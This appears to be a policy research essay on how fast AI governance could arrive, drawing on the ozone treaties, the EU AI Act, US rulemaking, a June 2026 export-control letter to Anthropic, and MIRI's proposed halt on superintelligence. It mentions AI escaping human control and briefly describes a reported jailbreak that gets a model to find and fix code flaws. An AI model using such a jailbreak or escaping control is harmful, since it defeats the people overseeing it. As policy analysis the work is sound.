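Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that binding international coordination on AI is close to impossible at present, mainly because the United States and China put national advantage first. They think a crisis could change this because it would "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes" and make cooperation look like the solution. They cite Chernobyl, and examine in detail the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

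They attribute the success of the response to the financial crisis to four conditions: the harm fell on all the major economies, institutions already existed, people understood the cause, and a few authorities could act quickly. The WannaCry cyberattack led to reforms in Britain but very little international governance. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments built no strong system for handling the next global emergency, because they blamed each other and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

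AI currently falls short on most of these conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves write that international institutions lack enforcement power and technical capacity, and that countries disagree about basic facts. The cause of an AI accident might be hard to establish, particularly if the company responsible controlled most of the evidence. A rival of the country where the accident happened might also see a chance to get ahead.

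The test ban also shows that a crisis can destroy an agreement. In spring 1960, negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban that would have exempted small underground tests, and leaders were due to meet in Paris in May to settle what remained. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of a deal at the summit. The testing moratorium then collapsed in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Of these two crises and the one over Cuba, only the Cuban crisis was followed by a treaty. Someone who looks only at disasters that preceded agreements will find Cuba and Chernobyl but miss the spy plane incident and Berlin.

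Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance. The fast cases support this advice, since negotiators in 1963 had a year-old draft, and those in 1986 had an established agency and recent guidelines. MIRI's draft is a start, but no government has proposed it. The 1962 draft was more useful because it was an official Western position on an issue that the two sides had debated for years. To prepare an AI treaty in the same way, American and Chinese officials would have to discuss its terms before a crisis. These talks would also take time, but they would require much less of the officials than signing a treaty.

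Even a well-prepared treaty will be in time only if the crisis comes early enough. Suppose the window for preventing uncontrollable AI closes in two years, and a crisis is certain to occur before then, with every date equally likely. A treaty that takes six months from crisis to entry into force, like the one on reporting nuclear accidents, would have a 75% chance of being in time. One that takes a year, about as long as the Partial Test Ban Treaty took after the Cuban Missile Crisis, would have a 50% chance. If the window is only one year, those chances fall to 50% and zero.

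These chances are generous, because the first serious accident might be one that nobody can contain, and a smaller one might lead only to guidelines, as Three Mile Island did. But if a crisis persuaded the leading countries to halt development immediately, as with the 1991 cuts, the pause could give them more time to negotiate. How long it lasted would depend on how long they trusted each other without inspections. The testing moratorium lasted less than three years.

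## The ozone treaties as an agreement built in steps

The ozone treaties are the strongest historical evidence that a process can start weak, run late and still work. The ozone layer, part of the upper atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once widely used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, release chlorine that destroys it. Scientists first warned of this in 1974, but no international limit on CFCs was in force until 1989. Countries have since ended almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

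### From a warning to a phase-out

The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in June 1974. It drew little immediate reaction, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021). Later that year, Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hair spray. Consumers began boycotts, and Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries phased out CFCs as spray propellants. Sprays made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, so the phase-outs were a substantial interim measure, but growth in other uses cancelled out the gain over the next decade.

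The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began organising an international response in 1975. Countries took until March 1985 to agree on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. It let them add binding rules later in separate agreements called protocols.

Two months later, British scientists reported that about 40% of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared during the southern spring. Atmospheric models had not predicted this "ozone hole", and the scientists had at first suspected that their instruments were faulty. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) write in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that the threat had by then proved "far worse than forecast".

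Because the framework already existed, negotiators could go straight to negotiating limits. They agreed on the Montreal Protocol 30 months after the convention, without waiting for the convention to take effect. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the convention became binding only in September 1988, a year after the Protocol was agreed.

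| Agreement | Date | Main effect on CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | March 1985 | No limits |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | A cut to half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London changes | June 1990 | A complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen changes | November 1992 | A complete phase-out by 1996 |

The 1987 text of the Protocol (available on EUR-Lex) was weaker than its headline figure. A country could exceed its production limit by up to 15% of its 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries, which had ten extra years to comply. The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, once countries responsible for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption had ratified it. The two-thirds threshold made sure the largest users took part without giving every small country a veto.

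### Tightening the limits without starting again

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change it in two ways. To control a new chemical, they must adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To cut a listed chemical faster, they can adopt an adjustment, which needs no ratification. Parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. They try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide, subject to conditions on which countries it includes. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice.

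The London meeting used both methods, and the adjustments took effect sooner than the amendment. The adjustments took just over eight months to enter into force, from 29 June 1990 to 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added new chemicals, needed ratifications and took more than two years.

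The Protocol also required the parties to review its controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, as UNEP noted when preparing for the first review. A government that thought the 1987 limits too weak could therefore accept them knowing it could soon argue for stronger ones.

Countries outside the treaty were a serious problem. When UNEP compared forecasts from different models for the negotiators, it emphasised that the results depended heavily on how fast CFC use grew in countries that did not comply. The Protocol therefore restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, and later certain products containing CFCs as well. Non-members that could show they were respecting the limits were exempt. Staying out meant losing customers and suppliers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. From 1990,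 a fund also helped developing countries pay to comply. The treaty now has 198 parties, according to UNEP.

Some AI governance researchers want to copy the framework-and-protocol structure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one proposal for a framework convention with nine possible protocols. But the first ozone limits took effect 45 months after negotiators adopted a framework that contained none, and there may not be that much time for AI. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) recommend a broad framework that includes specific obligations from the start wherever states already agree. This would save time, but states may not yet agree on the most dangerous subjects.

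The adjustment procedure looks more useful for AI than the empty framework. A treaty could begin with a loose limit on the computing power used to train AI and let its members tighten the limit within months. But members would have to accept in advance that others could outvote them, and in 1946 the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over atomic matters. In a treaty between only the United States and China, a two-thirds majority would require both to agree, so adjustments would save the time needed for ratification but would not overcome a refusal.

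### No treaty, a weak treaty and a late treaty

Several groups have used computer models to estimate what would have happened without the treaties. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes.

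Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, think it quite unlikely that governments would have allowed such growth until the middle of the century as the evidence mounted. They modelled a shorter period, using the actual weather from 1979 to 2013. One run used the observed levels of chemicals, and the other assumed that production grew by 3% a year after 1987. Without the Protocol, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. These results are less dramatic than the forecasts for 2065 but more believable, because they don't depend on governments ignoring obvious damage for decades.

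The original 1987 cuts would not have been enough. *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence* (1996), by Harry Slaper and colleagues, projected skin cancer rates among white people in Europe and the United States under three sets of rules:

- With no restrictions, the rate rose up to fourfold by 2100.
- With only the 1987 cuts, it rose up to twofold by 2100.
- With the Copenhagen limits, it peaked at almost 10% above normal around 2060.

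On these figures, the 1987 cuts alone would have prevented about two-thirds of the extra cases in 2100, but the rate would still have been rising. Van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues (2013), in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, write that a true recovery of the ozone layer became possible only in 1992. Much of the value of the weak first treaty therefore came from the stronger limits that followed it.

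Scenarios in *Future Chlorine-Bromine Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter Prather, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote after the London meeting, show the harm from delay most clearly. Under the rules then in force, they expected chlorine in the lower atmosphere to fall back to its 1985 level in 2027. Phasing out CFCs and one related chemical three years earlier would bring that date forward by ten years. The peak would be only about 4% lower, but total exposure to chlorine above the 1985 level would fall by a third. If the effect is similar in the other direction, three years of delay would have added about a decade of elevated chlorine. Their model left out chemicals stored in old equipment, so they trusted it to compare policies but not to predict exact dates.

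Willi and colleagues examined the much longer delay that actually occurred. They asked what would have happened if the world had begun replacing CFCs in 1975, with technology that was available or soon would be, at the pace countries later managed under the Protocol. They estimated that outside the polar regions, the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere would have peaked about 20% lower, and recovery would have come about 20 years sooner. Over the poles, the peak would have been about 30% lower and recovery 25 years sooner.

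Even this immediate response would not have prevented the Antarctic hole, because the CFCs in use before 1974 were enough to cause it. The scenario may understate what early action could have achieved, since it leaves several other ozone-depleting chemicals uncontrolled. But it also assumes that governments would have acted on a theory that many scientists still doubted, at a time when researchers expected noticeable damage only in the middle of the 21st century.

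### Why the delay was survivable

Ozone damage depended on a stock of chemicals that had built up over decades. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 52 years and CFC-12 for about 102, so no single year's emissions determined the outcome. These long lifetimes also meant that the delay did lasting harm, because the stock takes much longer to shrink than it took to grow.

Each tonne of ozone-depleting chemicals that countries avoided emitting also reduced the damage, regardless of who would have emitted it. Violations and loopholes therefore delayed recovery without preventing it. For example, the Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that 3.6% escapes and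 that the extra emissions could delay recovery in mid-latitudes by seven years.

Production was concentrated too. The chemical company DuPont alone had about a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s. It identified a substitute for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. DuPont came to see regulation as a business opportunity. Willi and colleagues note that nobody produced the substitute commercially until after the Protocol. Other industries changed quickly once limits were coming. After one year of research, Bell Laboratories and AT&T found a cleaning fluid that could replace half the use of another CFC. Few consumers noticed the transition.

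Finally, the ozone layer can repair itself. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the expected dates of its return to 1980 levels as about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The delay still harmed people. Even with full compliance, van Dijk and colleagues expect the extra skin cancers caused by ozone depletion to peak at 170 to 200 per million people each year in north-eastern Australia. But the harm will eventually decline, and it never threatened governments' ability to correct their mistake.

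### Whether AI meets the same conditions

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive. It warns that AI develops faster, involves more diverse actors and affects competition more immediately. Jehn (2026) argues that the lessons of the ozone treaties do not transfer straightforwardly even to climate change, another environmental problem.

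AI most closely resembles the CFC case in how concentrated production is. Only a few companies build the most capable AI, and they depend on specialised chips, so governments could start by regulating a small number of firms. But AI models are much easier to copy than chemical plants, so production may not stay concentrated for long. Trade restrictions could help, as they did with CFCs, but they would put less pressure on a country with its own chips and a large home market.

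The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to substitutes. Damage to ozone was a side effect of the gases used in refrigerators, and chemists could remove it without losing the cooling. With AI, the ability to plan and do research without supervision may be both what customers want and what makes a system dangerous. Narrower systems could replace such a system for some purposes, and a company with good safety methods might support rules requiring them, much as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. It would be less likely to support rules that meant giving up its most profitable product.

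The stock of dangerous AI may not shrink, either. Natural processes slowly clear the atmosphere of CFCs and their chlorine, so levels fall once every factory stops production. If every company stops training larger models, that can keep the stock of dangerous AI from growing, but the existing models and published methods remain, and better hardware can make it cheaper to repeat the work.

### Irreversible thresholds and gradual risk

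The most important difference between AI and ozone depletion may be how the harm would arrive. Yudkowsky thinks no agreement can help once someone builds a superhuman AI that nobody can control, so a treaty that came two years late would be worthless. A two-year delay in the ozone treaty would have meant more skin cancer and a later recovery.

Others expect the risk to build gradually, as it does month by month in Gan's model. On this view, each dangerous project prevented lowers the risk, as each tonne of CFCs avoided limits damage to the ozone layer, so even weak early rules are worth having. But the comparison is imperfect, because a risk that grows gradually can still end in an irreversible disaster.

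Partial limits can also help if there is a threshold but nobody knows where it is. Suppose the fatal level of capability is equally likely to be anywhere between today's level and some much higher one. A permanent cap halfway between them would halve the risk, while a rule that slowed development would only give countries more time. Uncertainty about the threshold thus favours an early cap, even a loose one, provided countries keep it in place and tighten it as they learn more.

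The ozone layer had thresholds too. Countries acted too late to avoid the first, the Antarctic hole, but it was seasonal, far from most people and reversible. The second would have been much worse. When Newman and colleagues simulated a world without CFC regulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed steady until about 2053 and then collapsed almost to zero within five years. The Antarctic hole became visible almost 70 years before the simulated collapse, and governments acted on the warning.

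Whether an AI treaty could also succeed after a late start depends largely on whether a serious but containable failure comes well before an uncontainable one. With several years between the two, governments could tighten a weak agreement in response to the first, but if the gap were only six months, even the London adjustments would have taken too long.

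## AI regulation in the European Union and the United States

A government can regulate companies on its own territory without a rival power's agreement, so domestic rules ought to arrive sooner than treaties, but their speed varies widely. The European Union took 39 months to turn its proposed AI Act into law and has since postponed much of it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that made it switch off two of the world's most capable AI models the same day.

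### The AI Act from proposal to postponement

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. This approach suited software built for a single purpose but was an awkward fit for models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write fluent text on almost any subject and had no single intended use.

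The member governments added general-purpose AI to their version of the AI Act in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, and the European Parliament wrote stricter rules for it in June 2023. In December 2023, the two sides agreed on duties for all developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The slow procedure helped here, because a law finished in early 2022 would probably have left out general-purpose models, the technology that now matters most.

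The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and as the law firm Cooley explains, its obligations apply in stages.

| Date | Legal step | What leading AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 wrote fluent text but often failed at simple arithmetic |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text, including general-purpose models | GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam |
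| August 2024 | Entry into force | Google DeepMind's systems had just reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | OpenAI's o1 outscored experts with doctorates on a test of difficult science questions |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Models from two companies had just reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad |
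| July 2026 | The postponement of the high-risk rules takes effect | Anthropic's newest models could find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them |
| December 2026 | New bans and a watermarking duty are due to apply | AI accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of improving its models, on METR's tentative estimate |

The high-risk requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of what Euronews (2025) called a plan to simplify the EU's digital regulations. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, Parliament and ministers formally adopted it in June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

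Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or education, have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. For stand-alone systems, that is more than six and a half years after the rules were proposed, and for products it is more than seven. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so AI may be able to replace human AI researchers before the rules for hiring systems apply.

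PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the official reason for the postponement was to make sure the necessary standards and support were in place. The standards, which tell companies in technical detail how to comply, were still being drafted after the Act came into force, so the 39 months don't include this delay. The delay looks like slowness rather than unwillingness, since the drafters would presumably finish if they had more time. But the Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on business, and nothing prevents another postponement in 2027.

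The amendment took only eight months from proposal to entry into force. It was much smaller than the original law, and it spared companies a burden. Still, the EU's institutions can evidently legislate in under a year when they face a deadline and want the same result.

### The parts that applied early

The postponement did not cover the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of systemic-risk models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Lawmakers added this part of the Act late, but it is the most relevant to the acute risk period. It also began to apply well before the high-risk rules, which were at the centre of the Commission's original proposal.

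It is harder to tell how much these duties have changed what companies do. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, while Meta refused. The three signatories already had safety policies of their own, so their signatures are weak evidence of the law's effect. Under the 2024 text, the Commission also had to wait until August 2026 to fine developers of these models or make them withdraw one from the EU market.

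The 2026 amendment tightened some rules. It gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans start on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The duty to watermark AI-generated content was due to begin the same day.

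The Act is therefore a cumulative measure. Companies can report accidents under it even though the rules on hiring software have not started. But it does not limit how capable a model may be, so the acute risk period would continue even if every company fully complied.

### How long American rules take

In the United States, agencies write most detailed rules under laws that Congress has passed. As GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) explains, in the usual procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, invites public comments, and then publishes a final rule. White House staff review significant drafts before publication. People harmed by a rule can generally challenge it in court, and judges can strike it down if they find it "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise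 unlawful.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, measured how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took to issue each of its 58 significant workplace standards from 1981 to 2010. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years. On average, more than half of the time passed before OSHA published a proposal. Its staff had to show that employers in every affected industry could comply and could afford to, which often meant visiting workplaces whose owners could refuse them entry.

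The libertarian Cato Institute timed major rules (those with an economic effect of at least $100 million) from across the government and got a very different result.

| Rules | When the clock starts | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | 93 months (average) |
| The same 58 standards | Publication of the proposal | 39 months (average) |
| The 9 of those standards for which Congress or a court set a timetable | First public sign of work | 55 months (average) |
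| 361 major rules from 71 agencies and sub-agencies, 2005–2014 | First entry in the government's regulatory agenda | 401 days (median) |

The Cato Institute was disputing the law professor Thomas McGarity's 1992 claim that rulemaking had "ossified", meaning that extra procedures and court challenges had made it so difficult that agencies were looking for other ways to set policy. Other scholars had also found little evidence of widespread ossification. Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that nothing in their data contradicted the theory and that the harm was serious.

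Much of the difference comes from what each side counts. An agency may work on a rule for some time before the rule appears on the regulatory agenda, and the Cato Institute deliberately left out delays from lawsuits. A median also doesn't show how long the slow cases took, and 40 of the 361 rules took more than five years. Neither sample includes rules that agencies never finished. OSHA began work on a standard for silica dust in 1997 and still had not completed it when the GAO reported in 2012.

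Agencies can move quickly when a president wants them to. Congress passed major banking and health insurance laws in 2010, and agencies had completed 61 major rules under those laws by the end of 2012. The Cato Institute concluded that regulators can hurry when they choose, but saw this as a reason to worry about careless rules.

A rule that took 401 days might be in time for AI. It would have about a 45% chance if the window is equally likely to close at any point in the next two years. But the 61 quick rules carried out laws that Congress had just passed. An article in Just Security, which covers law and national security, argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits for AI models without such a law or existing statutory power. The 401 days would therefore start only after Congress acts.

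### Emergency rules in court

OSHA has a faster option for emergencies, a temporary standard that binds employers immediately. It can issue one if workers face grave danger and the standard is necessary to protect them, and then has six months to replace it with a permanent one. On paper, this is an ideal way to combine an interim measure with a longer process.

OSHA's power to issue temporary standards has worked badly. The agency issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down at least part of five. It issued no more until the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Supreme Court blocked its rule on vaccination and testing about ten weeks after publication.

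The asbestos case from 1983 is the most worrying precedent for AI. OSHA estimated that six months under a lower exposure limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found this projection too uncertain to prove grave danger over such a short period and said the analysis deserved public scrutiny. OSHA had long-term studies of people who had fallen ill from asbestos, whereas a regulator trying to stop an AI that might escape human control would have only forecasts, laboratory tests and perhaps some minor accidents.

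Mine regulators have had more success with a similar power. They issued five emergency standards between 1987 and the GAO's report, and nobody challenged them in court. They oversee a single industry and inspect every mine at least twice a year, so they know it well. Judges also review their standards less strictly than OSHA's. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee even fewer companies and could build similar knowledge if Congress let it inspect them.

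Some of OSHA's ordinary standards suffered from haste too. The quickest of the 58 set limits for more than 400 air contaminants in 15 months, and an appeals court threw it out because OSHA had not shown a significant risk from each substance. OSHA also completed a standard on repetitive strain and similar injuries a year after proposing it, by assigning nearly 50 standards staff instead of the usual five, but Congress cancelled it. But four narrower standards that took less than two years survived at least in part.

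### Eighteen days in June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order. Executive orders need no vote or public comment, but they can only direct agencies within existing law. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability.

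The order stated that nothing in its section on AI models authorised mandatory licensing. Agencies kept the powers they already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had just released. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, including foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

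Private letters of this type are called "is-informed" letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department uses them to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No previous letter had been nearly as broad as this one.

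Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require licences when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department stretched both, since it had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress.

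Very few people had to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary licence application would have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but he denied that the decision rested on a phone call.

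The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but if its account is accurate, the government withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people because of a weakness that competing products shared.

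The restriction ended through negotiation. On 26 June, a second letter let selected partners use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported Fable's worldwide return on 1 July. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed in return to search for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The department's AI laboratory also tested a new safety filter. Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, said it was unclear which of the changes had persuaded officials.

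No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Whether states can act in days

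The letter shows that a government can override a leading AI company in a single day, so states do not always need years of consultation to act. A cabinet secretary signed it without needing a vote, and the company complied.

The preparation took longer. Congress had passed the main law eight years earlier, and officials already knew how to write "is informed" letters. Anthropic and the government had also tested Fable's safeguards together in the weeks before its launch. These arrangements helped the Commerce Department as the 1962 draft had helped the test ban negotiators, although nobody had designed them for recalling an AI model.

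More fundamentally, the action barely counts as an interim measure for preventing disaster, because it restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop anyone from building new ones. Anthropic could keep training, although the ban on access for its foreign employees may have hindered this until officials exempted them for Mythos on 26 June. Its American competitors could continue as before, and the letter did not bind Chinese developers.

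Officials could send similar letters to every leading American developer, covering models still in training. The companies would then have to keep their foreign researchers away from the work or stop it. But such an order would need to last for months or years to be much use, which would give opponents time to challenge it in court. Legion filed its lawsuit on the eleventh day, and Mayer Brown's analysis suggests it had strong arguments. Courts usually give presidents more freedom on national security than on workplace safety, so the government might still win, but a pause that depended on winning would be risky.

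The letter continued to have influence after it lost its legal force. On 26 June, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still in place, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The general release followed on 9 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the new arrangement voluntary "in name only". A White House official rejected this view in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release a model. Kessler's testimony fits the critics' description better. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the framework.

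An order that lasted 18 days thus gave the government some lasting power over releases. In OpenAI's case, this power delayed a general release by 13 days. Both companies had reason to cooperate, since they gave up little by cooperating and a fight with the government could have been expensive. A company that had to give up its lead permanently would be more likely to go to court.

### The case for slow procedure

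Public procedure gives people a chance to catch mistakes before a rule does harm. If the Commerce Department had published its evidence, other companies could have tested whether their own models had the same weakness, and outside experts could have judged how serious it was. Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, similarly argues in *The 30-Day problem*, writing about the AI Act, that long deliberation often reveals risks that hasty decisions miss. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which were added late in the drafting, are an example, although lawmakers were lucky that ChatGPT appeared before they had finished.

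The danger of abuse is at least as serious. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Steptoe quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser in the administration, who could not tell whether the June letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but secrecy would make both hard to detect.

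Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for the document, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. This secrecy also makes it hard for another government to copy the framework or rely on it in a treaty.

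Slow procedure also protects existing rules. A second article from the Cato Institute describes how courts stopped the first Trump administration from delaying or repealing several environmental rules because officials had skipped required steps. The legal scholar Aaron Nielson calls rules that are hard to undo in this way "sticky". An AI company planning several years ahead would have more reason to obey a sticky limit than a limit the next commerce secretary could withdraw by letter. If an interim measure has to hold while diplomats negotiate, a sticky rule might be worth some delay at the start.

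Delay can still cause harm. OSHA expected its emergency asbestos standard to save lives, and the court that struck it down did not have to show that waiting was safer. With AI, a two-year review could finish too late for regulators to act. An unnecessary restriction is usually easier to correct than a late one. Fable's customers lost access for less than three weeks, whereas nobody could recall an AI that had already escaped control.

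Governments could act first and hold the full review afterwards. Enow suggests that permanent expert bodies make technical decisions quickly, within limits set by elected representatives. Congress had several AI bills before it by August, and the Center for American Progress wants it to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

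OSHA's experience suggests two ways such a power could fail. Its staff could not gather the evidence for a permanent standard in six months, and judges wanted proof of danger that the agency could not supply in advance. An AI law could allow a year and tell courts to accept well-supported forecasts as evidence, but both changes would make the power easier to misuse. Requiring officials to publish their reasons within days and letting an independent body see any classified evidence would reduce that risk without delaying the first order.

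## Proposed international agreements to halt or slow AI

A US government order can stop an American company within a day, but it doesn't bind China. Two groups have published detailed plans for an agreement that would bind both countries. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task), for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence by about ten years. Neither group says how long the negotiations would take, so testing the plans against the window requires combining their deadlines with the record of past treaties.

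### A halt on training and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement's main limit is on training, the computation that creates or improves a model. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and at about a quarter of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

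A limit on computing power weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a permitted run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

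Members would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a facility that inspectors monitor. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes. Yudkowsky had asked in 2022 what Critch's "AI immune system" would do to a country that refused, and MIRI's researchers openly include force in their answer.

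The deadlines in the proposed agreement all apply after governments have agreed to it. An earlier draft from MIRI gives members 120 days from entry into force to find their chips and move them into declared facilities. In the November 2025 version, a government suspected of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The earlier draft had a 15-member council that decided most matters by majority. The later one starts with a council of two members, the United States and China, which can amend the agreement by consensus. This avoids a new round of ratification for every change but gives each country a veto.

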